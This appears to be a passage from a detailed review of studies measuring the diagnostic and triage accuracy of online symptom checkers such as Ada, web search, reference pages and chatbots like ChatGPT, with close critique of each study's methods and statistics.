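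Their own experiment shows the limits of this consistency. Seven doctors entered the same 64 written cases, and in 58 of the 448 entries (13%) they left out a symptom or added one. In one case, about a woman with a painful, swollen arm after an operation, a doctor added sudden weakness in the arm, which raised the advice from care within a few hours to immediate care. The program applied its rules correctly to what each doctor entered, but two people with the same illness can still get different results because they answer the questions differently.

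A company that makes a symptom checker can freeze a version, test it on thousands of cases and release it only if it passes, much as Ada says it does. But Hill, Sim and Mills (2020), in *The quality of diagnosis and triage advice*, found that some symptom checkers performed differently on the web and in the app stores, even under the same name. Chatbot companies can freeze a version too. The advantage of a fixed product therefore depends on whether a company chooses to offer one, although the makers of symptom checkers have more reason to do so.

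### Measured accuracy from 2015 to 2020

The 51% that Mehrotra and colleagues compared with ChatGPT comes from *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015). The symptom checkers in that audit listed the correct condition first in 34% of cases. They included it in their first 20 suggestions in only 58% of cases, according to I.M. Matters (2015), a newsletter for American internists. Physicians listed the correct condition first 72.1% of the time, according to the review *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*.

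Hill and colleagues repeated the exercise with symptom checkers available in Australia, using 30 of the 2015 cases and 18 new ones, some about local illnesses. Ceney and colleagues used 44 of the 2015 cases and added six, including one on Covid-19. In *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022) reused all 45 of the 2015 cases, which a research assistant entered between June and December 2020.

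| Audit | Symptom checkers that suggested causes | Correct cause first | Correct cause in a longer list | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semigran and colleagues | 19 | 34% | 58% in first 20 | Harvard researchers, no industry funding |
| Hill and colleagues | 27 | 36% | 58% in first 10 | Australian university researchers, no industry funding |
| Ceney and colleagues | 9 | 37.7% | 51.0% in first 5 | Mainly an analytics company, with industry funding |
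| Schmieding and colleagues | 14 | 45.5% (median) | 71.1% in first 10 (median) | Berlin university researchers |

The third row probably understates how well the tools did. Ceney and colleagues report that only nine of their 12 tools suggested causes, and nine tools given 50 cases each can complete at most 450 runs. But their 37.7% is 206 correct answers out of 548 runs, so the total must include runs of tools that gave only advice on urgency. If the paper describes the tools correctly, the nine that suggested causes listed the correct one first in at least 46% of their runs, and within the first five in at least 62%. These rates are close to what Schmieding and colleagues found later the same year.

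Some symptom checkers seem to have improved. Schmieding and colleagues were able to retest seven of the diagnostic tools from 2015 on the same cases, and six of them listed the right condition first more often than before. The median for all tools rose by ten percentage points, but the follow-up used a more favourable selection of apps because the team left out those with poor user ratings or fewer than 100,000 downloads. The cases and their answers had also been public for five years, and the researchers warn that developers may have tuned their programs on them, a problem that also affects tests of language models. Hill and colleagues used 18 new cases and found a median of only 34.3%. That is consistent with tuning, though they also tested an earlier and less selective set of tools.

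The symptom checkers did far worse on rare diseases than on common ones. In the Australian tests, they listed the correct diagnosis first 42% of the time for common conditions but only 4% of the time for uncommon ones (7 of 184 tests). Some failures came from how a program handled several symptoms together. When Hill and colleagues entered chest pain, sweating and breathlessness into a checker offered by the American Association of Retired Persons, it found no possible cause. For chest pain alone, it listed 51 possible causes, with heart attack second. At that time, the Mayo Clinic's checker did not list fever among the main complaints for adults.

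All of these results predate the language models that Ada and others have added to their products. They show fairly well how symptom checkers performed up to 2020, but are weak evidence of how the best ones perform now.

### The spread between products

The *Medical Journal of Australia* announced Hill and colleagues' results under the headline "two in three diagnoses wrong" (Swannell, 2020, *Online symptom checkers*). That was true on average, but the best tool put the right cause first in 61% of its cases and the worst in 12%. Ceney and colleagues found a similar spread, from 22.2% to 72.0%. At their rates, someone with 50 different illnesses would get the right first suggestion about 36 times from the best tool and 11 times from the worst. Most people use one symptom checker at a time, so their results depend on that tool's accuracy, not on the average.

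The 2015 audit, published in *BMJ*, had the same problem. According to Comstock's MobiHealthNews report on the study, DocResponse listed the correct condition first in half its cases, and Isabel included it among the first 20 suggestions 84% of the time, compared with 62% for WebMD.

Makers of the better tools stress such differences. *Does an App a Day Keep the Doctor Away?* cites a comparison in which Ada suggested the right condition just over 70% of the time, general practitioners just over 82%, and Babylon, another symptom checker, about 32%. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* points out that Ada's own team led that study. The result may well be right, but a company that tests its competitors chooses the cases and the scoring rules, and has less reason to publish if its own product does worse.

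Ada also did better than a rival in *Comparison of Two Symptom Checkers (Ada and Symptoma) in the Emergency Department*, in which 437 patients used both tools themselves. Ada made fewer suggestions than Symptoma but more often gave a diagnosis that was plausible or identical to the doctors' final one. Both tools were much less accurate than the doctors. Symptoma gave its top suggestions an average probability of 79% when they were wrong and 75% when they were right, so patients who relied on the percentage would have trusted the wrong answers slightly more.

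The real spread in quality is probably somewhat smaller than the published ranges, partly because the top scorer among a dozen tools has usually had some luck. The 72.0% in the study by Ceney and colleagues has a 95% confidence interval of 52.8% to 88.0%. Some tools also skip cases they aren't designed for, such as those about children, so the tools aren't all scored on the same cases. In the follow-up by Schmieding and colleagues, only Everyday Health and Symptomate came near the physicians' 72.1%, and neither had assessed all 45 cases.

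Even so, differences this large can't all be due to chance. Supporters can reasonably say that a poor average doesn't count against the best symptom checkers. But someone who finds a symptom checker through a search engine can't easily tell whether it is a good one.

### What regulation adds so far

Regulation could make companies accountable for their symptom checkers. A program offered for assessing symptoms has a medical purpose, which can bring it under medical device rules in many countries. Ada's app carries the European CE mark as a medical device, according to *Diagnostic Performance of an App-Based Symptom Checker in Mental Disorders*. With this mark, the maker declares that the product meets European requirements. Regulators then have a named manufacturer to hold responsible, but users can't learn from the mark how often the app is right.

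*Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* reports that, at the time of data collection, manufacturers had registered five of seven symptom checkers as Class I devices in the United Kingdom, the lowest-risk class. The status of the other two could not be established. All eight tools in the study, including one that gave no advice on urgency, had terms of use stating that they were "not designed to provide medical diagnosis, advice, or treatment". These terms make it hard to present the tools as regulated sources of diagnoses.

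Ceney and colleagues wrote in 2021 that symptom checkers had little or no regulatory oversight. Hill and colleagues reported that the Australian regulator did not treat them as medical devices. By March 2025 the position had improved only partly. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) wrote in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* that some products complied with American and European device rules, but that no certification process existed specifically for symptom checkers. They also mention a report that Symptoma had advised users with information from a homeopathy website. Regulation could therefore become a good argument for symptom checkers, but in these years it did little to help people tell a tool that was 70% accurate from one that was 20% accurate.

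### Whether symptom checkers are safer on urgency

Many researchers think advice on urgency is more useful to patients than a list of causes. Kopka and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin left diagnostic accuracy out of their review because they consider specific diagnoses of little or no use to people without medical training. They combined 19 studies and found triage accuracy of 11.5–90.0% for individual symptom checkers, 57.8–76.0% for language models and 47.3–62.4% for laypeople deciding unaided.

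Much of the range for symptom checkers comes from how researchers tested them. The 11.5% is Symptomate's score in the comparison that Ada's team led, which used six levels of urgency where most studies used three or four, giving each tool more ways to be wrong. In other studies Symptomate scored as high as 77.8%. The 90.0% is the score for Doctorlink, which appears only in the industry-funded study by Ceney and colleagues. Its confidence interval (69.1% to 100%) is so wide that the score must be based on far fewer than 50 cases. Both ends of the range therefore come from studies with commercial ties.

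The averages by level of urgency are more informative.

| Care the case required | Symptom checkers | Language models | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Urgent | 53.3% | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| Non-emergency | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

On these figures, symptom checkers recognised more emergencies than language models, which supports the claim that symptom checkers are safer. The language models scored very low on self-care because they sent nearly everyone to a doctor, which wastes time and may frighten people but isn't unsafe triage.

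However, the percentages come from different studies with different cases, so they are not closely comparable. Seventeen of the 19 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one respect. The language models were mostly versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4, and none was newer than 2024, so the figures are very weak evidence about the models people use now.

Some evidence also suggests that symptom checkers became less safe as they became less cautious. In *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, Schmieding, Mörgeli and colleagues (2021) asked 91 American adults to judge the urgency of the 45 cases from the 2015 audit. The symptom checkers of 2015 had recognised 80.6% of the emergencies, compared with 67.5% for the participants. They also raised more false alarms, calling 24.7% of the self-care cases emergencies, compared with 4.1% for the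 participants. Overall accuracy was about equal (58.0% for the symptom checkers and 60.9% for the participants), though the five best symptom checkers did better than most participants.

By 2020 symptom checkers had lost their advantage on emergencies. In the five-year follow-up, the median symptom checker recognised 51.9% of emergencies, down from 85.7% in 2015, while the median layperson recognised 73.3%. Only four of the 22 tools, including Ada, beat the median layperson at both spotting emergencies and ruling them out. Designers had evidently made the tools less cautious in response to complaints about false alarms, but overall triage accuracy changed little, from 59.1% in 2015 to 55.8% in 2020.

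A symptom checker can identify the right cause and still give the wrong advice about urgency. In 88 of the 234 evaluations in which a tool from 2020 listed the correct condition first, it gave the wrong level of urgency. About half of those errors were overcautious and the other half were unsafe. Some may reflect differences between national health systems, but Schmieding and colleagues doubt that countries disagree much about what counts as an emergency. Suggesting causes and advising on urgency are therefore separate abilities that need separate tests.

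### Swedish cases that had gone wrong before

Ilicki and colleagues gave Platform24's symptom checker what looks like a harder test. Swedish healthcare providers must report events that caused or could have caused serious harm, and the team collected 146 such reports about telephone advice from 2010 to March 2021. They could turn 69 into vignettes and dropped the others, mostly because the reports contained too little information, but also because some symptoms were so unusual that no protocol could have caught them. Seven doctors then used the checker as if they were the patients. After the team removed entries that didn't match the written case and five vignettes that were too vague, 390 entries remained. The checker gave the correct urgency in 91% of them and advice that was correct or more cautious in 94%.

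These figures are impressive for cases in which earlier advice had failed, but the test was easier than it sounds. Three of the authors used the Swedish national triage protocol to help decide the correct urgency, and Platform24 had built its rules on the same protocol. The test therefore largely measured how faithfully the program reproduces the protocol. The original errors may also have come from staff who didn't follow the protocol, in which case any program that did would correct them.

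The mix of cases also helped. Because the reports concerned serious events, 294 of the 390 entries required immediate care. A program that told everyone to seek help at once would have scored 75% on accuracy and 100% on safety. Platform24's checker distinguished between cases better than that, since it also gave the correct level for 73 of the 96 less urgent entries.

Fourteen of the 25 unsafe results came from a deliberate decision. Two of the cases were children who were drinking or urinating more than usual, which can be a sign of diabetes. The national protocol asks for an assessment within a few hours, but Platform24 allows 24 hours if the child has none of several warning signs, such as vomiting, confusion or breath that smells of acetone. An advantage of a rule-based tool is that anyone with access to the rules can find such a decision, argue about it and change it. Ilicki and colleagues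 caution against applying the 91% to the system as a whole, and they did not test suggested causes.

### Ada in a Portuguese care network

Vignettes can't measure what people do with the advice. The largest recent study of that question is ESSENCE, which examined the use of Ada inside the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private healthcare network. *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, March 2026) reports the results. Most of its authors worked for Ada or CUF. Germany's research ministry paid for the study through a programme financed by the European Union, and a CUF team independent of Ada audited the statistics.

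Between November 2023 and October 2024, 1,470 adults completed an assessment with Ada and agreed to share the report with a CUF doctor. Before the assessment and again after reading the report, they said where they planned to seek care. The researchers then checked CUF's records for visits over the next 14 days and sent a survey to anyone with no recorded visit. Three senior CUF doctors later judged which kind of care would have been most appropriate, without knowing Ada's advice or the patient's plans.

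Of those who answered both times, 33.0% changed their plan after reading the report, and the share who were unsure what to do fell from 12.6% to 5.0%. The main result covers 382 people who did not go to an emergency department. The doctors judged 29.8% of their original plans appropriate, compared with 64.4% of the care they received.

Most of that improvement did not appear immediately after people read Ada's report, when the share of appropriate plans in a nearly identical group rose only from 30.0% to 35.3%. Across the whole study, more people planned to see a specialist after the report (57.3%) than before it (53.0%). But among those whose later behaviour was known, only 29.8% saw a specialist, while 42.1% used primary care. Between the second question and the visit, the app showed them buttons for booking a video consultation or a same-day appointment. Cotte and colleagues acknowledge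 that they can't separate the effect of the medical advice from that of these convenient options, though the booking buttons look more important.

The results for emergency care are mixed. Of 96 people who had planned to go to an emergency department, 37 went elsewhere or stayed at home. The doctors could assess 29 of these decisions and agreed with 27. The other two patients, one with pneumonia and one with a suspected broken wrist, had not followed Ada's advice to seek emergency care. The article's discussion describes a reduction in emergency visits, but its figures show an increase, with 13.4% planning such a visit and 21.2% making one. Many of the extra visits were probably justified, since 54 of the 95 emergency visits that the doctors considered appropriate came from people who hadn't planned to go.

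The study had no control group, so some patients may have got better or worse, or taken a relative's advice. The researchers knew what happened to only 721 of the 1,470 participants, and the participants were a small and unusual part of the 33,746 people the app invited. People who meant to stay at home had little reason to share a report with a doctor. CUF's patients can also get appointments quickly, unlike patients in many public systems.

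ESSENCE gives better evidence about Ada's urgency advice than about its suggested causes. The doctors considered the advice the most appropriate in 77.0% of 385 cases outside the emergency department, well above the averages for symptom checkers in the earlier audits, although those audits marked advice differently. The article does not report how often Ada's listed conditions matched the doctors' diagnoses. CUF doctors filled in 163 surveys about the symptom reports, and the team plans to publish the doctors' views separately.

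## The case for medical reference pages and web search

The main argument for reference pages is that an editor has checked the text and a publisher answers for it. Anyone can open a page on the NHS website, see who published it and when editors last reviewed it, and point out a mistake. Nobody can inspect a chatbot's answer this way before a patient reads it, because the chatbot writes it when the patient asks. Symptom checkers are also hard to inspect because they usually don't show their probabilities.

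A page also lists several possible causes together, with the warning signs that call for urgent care. The woman with the sudden headache may take it for another migraine until the Mayo Clinic's page shows her other explanations. If she doubts that page, she can compare it with another. Searching is also still a common habit, which newer tools would have to replace. In a University of Oxford trial of chatbots, most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted health site.

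Comparing pages gives less protection than it seems to, because many other sites reuse the NHS's text, so two pages that agree may have the same source. Many readers don't check at all. Microsoft researchers White and Horvitz (2009) cite a survey in which 75% of people did not verify details such as the source and date of health information. In a search test described in *Adolescents’ self-efficacy and digital health literacy*, most of the teenagers reached official or well-known health sites, but mostly by taking the first result that wasn't an advertisement.

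### Finding a cause and checking one

A page shows every reader the same text, so it can't rank the causes for an individual, and readers have to do that themselves. The teenagers scanned the results for words that matched the symptoms. This kind of matching produces something like the "fit" list in Ada DX, which ignores how common each disease is.

People search the web both to find possible diagnoses and to check one they already have in mind. A participant in *Reducing Negative Outcomes of Online Consumer Health Information* said she googles her symptoms if she doesn't know what is wrong, but if she has an idea of what it might be, she googles that.

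Disease pages look better suited to checking a diagnosis, since editors file them by name, but their lists of symptoms don't show how much each symptom counts. In the invented figures used earlier, light bothers 80% of people with migraine and 50% of people with a brain haemorrhage, so sensitivity to light multiplies the odds of migraine against haemorrhage by only 1.6. A sudden start occurs in 2% of people with migraine and 80% of people with a haemorrhage, so it divides those odds by 40. Three matches as weak as light sensitivity would multiply the odds by about 4, far too little to offset one sudden start. A reader who ticks off three symptoms on a migraine page could easily think they outweigh it.

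In early 2017, Kwakernaak, Eekhof and colleagues showed 155 Dutch adults without medical training a picture or description of one of four harmless conditions, and classified the search terms each person typed (*Patients’ Use of the Internet to Find Reliable Medical Information*, 2019). Two-thirds searched for symptoms, and half of these found the right diagnosis. Just under a quarter searched for a disease they already suspected, and 31% of them were right. The rest searched within a general area, such as skin conditions, and a third of them were right.

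This difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which case each person had and for other factors. The hardest case, which only 20% got right, was a picture of a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless brown growth on the skin. Many people suspected melanoma, searched for that, and still thought it was skin cancer afterwards. But 92% of the people with a case of positional vertigo (brief spinning dizziness when the head moves) started from symptoms, and the paper's totals imply that only about a quarter of them were right. Kwakernaak and colleagues advise doctors to steer patients towards searching by symptom, but their data don't justify that advice.

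The skin cases do show how checking goes wrong. Someone who compares a brown growth with pictures of melanoma will find a resemblance, and the melanoma page may not show the harmless growths that look similar. But skipping the check is no better. Of another 34 people who said they recognised their condition and did no search, only nine were right.

High-quality pages seemed to help. Of the people who used at least one site that scored high on a standard quality scale, 64% found the right diagnosis, and the association held after adjustment. Hospitals and doctors' associations had developed many of these sites. But people who used only low-quality sites did better (52%) than those whose best site was of middling quality (34%), which is hard to explain if quality made the difference. Participants named the sites where they had found their diagnosis, so some may have reached a good page because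 they already had the right diagnosis in mind.

### How much a search improves people's answers

The largest test is *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* (Levine and Mehrotra, 2021), which used the 48 short cases that researchers later gave to GPT-3. In April 2019, 5,000 American adults imagined that the patient was a close relative and made three guesses at the cause, before and after searching the web. They searched for about 12 minutes on average, and the share whose guesses included the right cause rose from 49.8% to 54.0%.

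Medical students gained more from web search. In *Relationship between diagnostic accuracy and self-confidence among medical students* (2025), Yanagita, Ishizuka and colleagues gave ten written cases to 48 fifth-year students at a Japanese university hospital between March and July 2022. The students named one diagnosis for each case, first unaided and then with Google, and their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 76.2%.

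We can also use the counts in the three papers to calculate how often a search corrected a wrong answer and how often it replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

| Study | Who searched | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Mehrotra | American adults, three guesses | 49.8% | 54.0% | 19% | 11% |
| Kwakernaak and colleagues | Dutch adults, one guess | 11% | 44% | 40% | 24% (4 of 17) |
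| Yanagita and colleagues | Japanese medical students, one guess | 63.6% | 76.2% | 42% | 4% |

The students were much better than the American public at correcting errors and keeping right answers. They had passed national examinations and had learned to turn a patient's story into precise medical search terms. The cases also helped, because they described common diseases with distinctive symptoms, in medical language that a student could type straight into Google. Seven young doctors had each diagnosed all ten correctly. A student who saw a list of possible causes in the search results could often tell which fitted the patient. Students who lacked the knowledge to filter the results told interviewers that the amount of information confused them.

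Even so, the students became more confident whether or not they were right. Confidence rose by an average of 1.2 points on a seven-point scale when an answer was wrong both before and after the search, and by 0.87 when it was right both times. Finding a page that agrees with an idea evidently reassures people even when the idea is wrong.

The Dutch gain is large partly because few participants knew the conditions at the start, and the researchers had excluded anyone who claimed to recognise them. The participants were also well educated and already used the internet for medical questions. The American result is a better guide to the general public, although its participants were judging cases about imaginary relatives.

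Levine and Mehrotra report that 85% of their participants kept their original diagnosis, and suggest that people search for support for what they already think. The 85% is probably too high, because the study must have counted people who swapped one wrong diagnosis for another as keeping their original. The 746 people it counted as changing their minds are exactly the 478 who went from wrong to right plus the 268 who went from right to wrong.

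Accuracy differed more by people's health and sex than by whether they had searched. After adjustment for other differences, people in poor health were right 16.3 percentage points more often than people in excellent health, and women were right 9.4 points more often than men. Searching raised accuracy by 4.2 points. Experience of illness seems to give people some of the knowledge they need to use a reference page. In the emergency cases, fewer than half named the right cause even after searching, although about 87% had recognised beforehand that the case was urgent.

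None of these three studies had a comparison group that reconsidered the case without searching, so some of the gains may come from the second look. There are also too few studies of real patients. Most of the studies (20) in the review *Web Use for Symptom Appraisal of Physical Health Conditions* did not check whether people later received a diagnosis.

Martin, Quaye and colleagues (2019), in *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching*, dealt with both problems. Their team, which included Google staff, recruited 300 people with new, less urgent symptoms in two Baltimore emergency departments. They randomly assigned a third to use Google with its health features, a third to use Google without them, and a third not to search. Everyone then listed three possible causes, and the researchers compared these with the clinician's three. At least two matched for 27.0% of people who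 had the health features, 28.3% of those who searched without them, and 23.8% of those who did not search, differences that could easily be due to chance.

The trial is fairly weak evidence that searching is useless. Nearly half the patients had looked up their symptoms before they arrived, the median search in the waiting room lasted under four minutes, and nobody clicked on a condition to read more about it. The trial therefore tested a quick look at search results more than it tested reference pages. Like the other three studies, it predates the machine-written summaries that now often appear above the links.

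### Web search compared with a symptom checker

*Search Engines vs. Symptom Checkers* (Cross, Mourad and colleagues, 2021) tested both tools with the same 64 Australian participants, most of them under 35 and none with medical training. Each participant worked through eight cases from the 2015 audit of symptom checkers, using a search engine built on Bing for four and a copy of the government-funded Healthdirect symptom checker for the other four. Correct diagnoses were rare with either tool, but search did better in seven of the eight cases and equally well in the eighth.

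The result is weak evidence about symptom checkers that name possible diagnoses, such as Ada, because the one tested did not. It gave information about the symptoms and advised how urgently to seek care, so participants had to infer the cause, whereas search results contain many disease names. The researchers had also chosen only cases for which Google had a prepared information card, so every correct diagnosis was a condition that is easy to look up. Both tools offered help with judging urgency, and there was no significant difference between them on that measure.

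Participants changed their diagnosis about 60% of the time with either tool, a far higher rate than in the American figures. Some of the gap probably comes from how Levine and Mehrotra counted changes. Cross and colleagues think search may have done better because people could explore and test ideas freely instead of following fixed steps. That is plausible, but a fair test would need a symptom checker that lists causes. Half the participants preferred the search engine and about a third preferred the symptom checker, although most had never used a symptom checker before.

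### Whether searching makes people fear rare diseases

The best-known objection to searching for symptoms online is that it leads people with a headache to fear a brain tumour. In *Cyberchondria*, White and Horvitz (2008) defined the term as an "unfounded escalation of concerns about common symptomatology" based on what people read online. In their first analysis, they took two harmless causes and one serious cause for each of three symptoms. They then measured each cause's share of the mentions in a random sample of web pages, in results from Microsoft's general search engine, and in results from its health search service, which drew on publishers such as the Mayo Clinic.

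| Symptom and serious cause | Random web pages | General search | Health search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache: brain tumour | 3% | 26% | 0% |
| Muscle twitches: ALS (motor neurone disease) | 7% | 50% | 0% |
| Chest pain: heart attack | 15% | 37% | 10% |

About 1 person in 10,000 develops a brain tumour in a year, so a reader who took the 26% as a probability would greatly overestimate the risk. The health service's results were much less alarming, which supports edited pages over general search. However, a reader who did have signs of a tumour would have found nothing about one in those results.

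White and Horvitz then examined 11 months of browsing records from people who had agreed to share them. Of the 11,158 sessions that included a search for a common symptom, 5.3% moved on to a serious illness or to more worried wording, and 7.4% to an ordinary explanation. The automatic count missed many cases, and after checking a sample by hand, the researchers estimated that about a third of sessions involved a serious illness. Some of those people, though, had searched for the illness before the symptom, so they were checking a fear they already had.

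These records show what people looked up, but White and Horvitz state that the records can't show whether anyone became anxious. They also surveyed 515 Microsoft employees, about a fifth of whom said that looking up basic symptoms often or always led them to material on serious illnesses. About two in five said the web had made them more anxious about their health, while about half said it had made them less anxious.

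Later studies that measured worry directly found no average increase. Levine and Mehrotra's participants rated their anxiety at 3.3 out of 5 both before and after searching. In the Dutch study, 34% thought the condition was severe both before and after the search. Anxiety didn't rise among the Baltimore patients either, but they gave their second rating after seeing a clinician, who may have calmed anyone frightened by what they found on Google.

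This is good evidence that searching doesn't frighten most people. It doesn't rule out harm to a minority, since an average can stay the same if some people calm down while others panic. In the browsing records, only 21 of 700 people had both a session that moved to a serious illness and one that moved to an ordinary cause, which suggests that some people are more inclined than others to pursue the worst explanation. Participants in two of the later studies were also thinking about symptoms they didn't have.

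*Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026) suggests that cyberchondria is less common on specialist medical sites, because an analysis of three medical search engines found more sessions about diseases than about symptoms. But two of the three served medical professionals, who would be expected to search by disease.

False reassurance from a web search can be worse than fear. *The Role of Web-Based Health Information in Help-Seeking Behavior* reports interviews with lung cancer patients and their relatives about their searches before the diagnosis. Some had concluded from what they read that the symptoms were serious, and others that they were not. The paper describes the search of only one reassured participant, who had started from a hypothesis.

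A chatbot could reduce the fear by explaining that most headaches are harmless, or increase it by agreeing with a worried user. The evidence so far is limited. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had asked chatbots about symptoms and surveyed 546 others in January 2026. People who rated the chatbot's explanations one point higher on a five-point scale scored 0.57 points higher on a scale of "calibrated illness appraisal", which included questions about whether AI had reduced their anxiety about minor symptoms and helped them recognise when they needed a doctor.

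Both ratings came from the same people at the same time, so a general liking for chatbots could have raised both. Ding and Wang did not measure worry before and after a conversation, and had no comparison group that used a search engine. Everyone surveyed had seen a health professional in the previous six months, so the survey left out people who asked a chatbot about a symptom and then did not seek care.

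## Results when the tools are given the same cases

When one team gives several tools the same cases and marks all the answers, differences between case collections and markers don't distort the comparison. Few teams have compared a language model with a consumer symptom checker this way. Teams have more often compared language models with expert systems for doctors, which check a patient's findings against a specialist database of diseases. These systems work much like symptom checkers, though patients don't normally use them.

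### Emergency patients in Rhode Island

Fraser and colleagues used the symptoms of 40 real patients, all adults waiting for a doctor at Rhode Island Hospital's emergency department. The patients described their complaints to Ada's checker on an iPad, but neither they nor the doctors treating them saw its suggestions. In 2023, a research assistant who didn't know the diagnoses entered Ada's record of each case into WebMD's checker, ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4.0, which ran on GPT-4. Each record included the patient's age, sex, a few existing conditions and a list of symptoms marked present or absent. Three emergency doctors who had not met the patients worked from the same records.

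Thirty cases had enough information to score the diagnosis, and 37 had enough to score the advice on urgency. The advice counted as correct if it agreed with at least two of the three reviewing doctors.

| | Ada (2018 version) | WebMD | ChatGPT 3.5 | ChatGPT 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cause first (of 30) | 9 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Correct cause in first three | 19 | 17 | 19 | 15 |
| Correct cause in first five | 21 | 18 | 19 | 18 |
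| Correct urgency (of 37) | 23 | 26 | 22 | 28 |
| Too cautious | 9 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Unsafe | 5 (14%) | 7 (19%) | 15 (41%) | 8 (22%) |

The reviewing doctors' first suggestion matched the emergency department's diagnosis 47% of the time, and at least one of their three suggestions matched it 69% of the time. The treating doctor could examine the patient and order tests, so nobody working from the record alone could be expected to match every diagnosis.

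In the study by Fraser and colleagues, the two symptom checkers and the chatbots found the right cause about as often as each other. Taken together, the symptom checkers put it first in 21 of 60 attempts and the chatbots in 22. With three suggestions, the symptom checkers were right 36 times and the chatbots 34 times. Fraser and colleagues report that none of the diagnostic differences was statistically significant. They still conclude that the symptom checkers "performed better overall than ChatGPT", which their diagnostic results don't support.

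The conclusion therefore depends on the urgency results, mostly those for ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe advice three times as often as Ada, and a difference that large would occur less than 1% of the time if the two tools were equally safe (P = .009). But ChatGPT 4.0 had only one more unsafe result than WebMD and three more than Ada, and it agreed with the doctors more often than either.

The paper describes the difference between WebMD and ChatGPT 3.5 as non-significant (P = .08), but its P values for WebMD and Ada seem to come from different versions of the test. The more lenient version gives about .04 for WebMD and .009 for Ada, while the stricter one gives about .08 and .02. With either version, the evidence is fairly good against ChatGPT 3.5 and very weak against ChatGPT 4.0.

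In some of its unsafe answers, ChatGPT 3.5 correctly suggested a heart attack, a kidney infection or a head injury but failed to recommend urgent care. Ada and WebMD appear to base their advice on the most serious condition they list, and Fraser and colleagues suggest the same rule for chatbots. The prompt may also have contributed to the unsafe answers. The researchers asked only "What is the diagnosis" and judged urgency from the advice that came with the answer, counting ChatGPT's stock sentence about consulting a healthcare professional as routine care. ChatGPT might have given different advice if asked directly about urgency.

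According to the paper, none of the patients could have safely stayed at home, so the study provides little evidence about how often each tool alarms people with minor complaints.

In six cases, doctors had tested a patient with chest pain for a heart attack, and the researchers accepted a heart attack or unstable angina as correct even if the tests ruled it out. This is reasonable, since the doctors had to consider those conditions, but it means a tool could raise its diagnostic score by naming a condition to rule out as well as by finding the cause. ChatGPT 4.0 also lost matches by giving broad answers such as "renal disease" where a specific disease would have counted. The added question often narrowed its lists, which may have lost it a few more matches.

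WebMD and the chatbots also had help that a patient using them at home would not, because Ada had already chosen the questions, including those about symptoms the patient turned out not to have. Fraser and colleagues write that WebMD might do worse when patients use it themselves, because it usually collects less information, and that nobody had yet established how well ChatGPT takes a history. Their study shows how well each tool interpreted Ada's history, using a 2018 checker and 2023 language models.

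### What a small sample can show

ChatGPT 3.5 and WebMD each put the right cause first in 12 of 30 cases (40%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 25% to 58%. True rates in that range fit the result reasonably well, and the other two tools' scores fall well within it.

Testing the tools on the same patients helps because only the cases that exactly one tool gets right can show which is better. The largest gap was between Ada, which had the correct diagnosis among its first three suggestions in 19 cases, and ChatGPT 4.0, which did in 15. Suppose Ada was right in those same 15 cases and four more. If the two tools were equally good, one of them would still be the only one right in all four of those extra cases one time in eight, by chance.

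When two tools are given the same cases, the test for a difference uses only the cases that one tool gets right and the other misses. Researchers usually want a probability below one in twenty that equally good tools would split these cases so unevenly, which requires a split of at least six to nil. A study of 30 cases therefore can't establish a difference smaller than 20 percentage points, and the difference must be larger if each tool gets some cases that the other misses. If only one tool is right in 30% of cases, and one tool is better by ten percentage points, a study needs about 230 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

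The trade news site AuntMinnie reported on a much smaller test than the one in Rhode Island, with six patients aged 65 or older who had waited more than a month for a diagnosis. GPT-4 gave the correct main diagnosis for four of them, clinicians for two, and the expert system Isabel DDx Companion for none.

Studies of life-threatening illness need far larger samples, because few people who consult a tool at home have such an illness. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues assume that it accounts for one in 200 uses of a symptom checker. They divide complaints into four levels of seriousness and want to measure the accuracy of urgency advice at each level to within about five percentage points, which takes 310 episodes per level. Collecting 310 life-threatening episodes would take 62,000 episodes in all, and testing suggested diagnoses would take even more. They want language models tested to the same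 standard. A study in an emergency department can collect serious cases much faster, which is one reason 37 patients were enough to expose a problem with ChatGPT 3.5.

### Expert systems for doctors

In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) compared DXplain with the March 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases based on real patients. Their own laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital has developed DXplain since the 1980s, and its knowledge base links more than 2,680 diseases to more than 6,100 findings. The cases were more than 20 years old, but the team found no sign that anyone had published them, so the language models had probably not seen the answers in training.

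Each tool produced a list of 25 diagnoses, once with the patient's laboratory results and once without.

| Cases with the correct diagnosis (of 36) | DXplain | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In first 25, without laboratory results | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| In first five, without laboratory results | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| In first 25, with laboratory results | 26 | 23 | 21 |
| In first five, with laboratory results | 14 | 13 | 8 |

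DXplain led or tied in every row, but no difference was statistically significant. The title of Mass General Brigham's press release, *traditional diagnostic decision support systems outperform generative ai*, is much stronger than these results justify. DXplain and Gemini tied in the second row, which is probably the most relevant to a patient, who has no laboratory results and is unlikely to read 25 suggestions.

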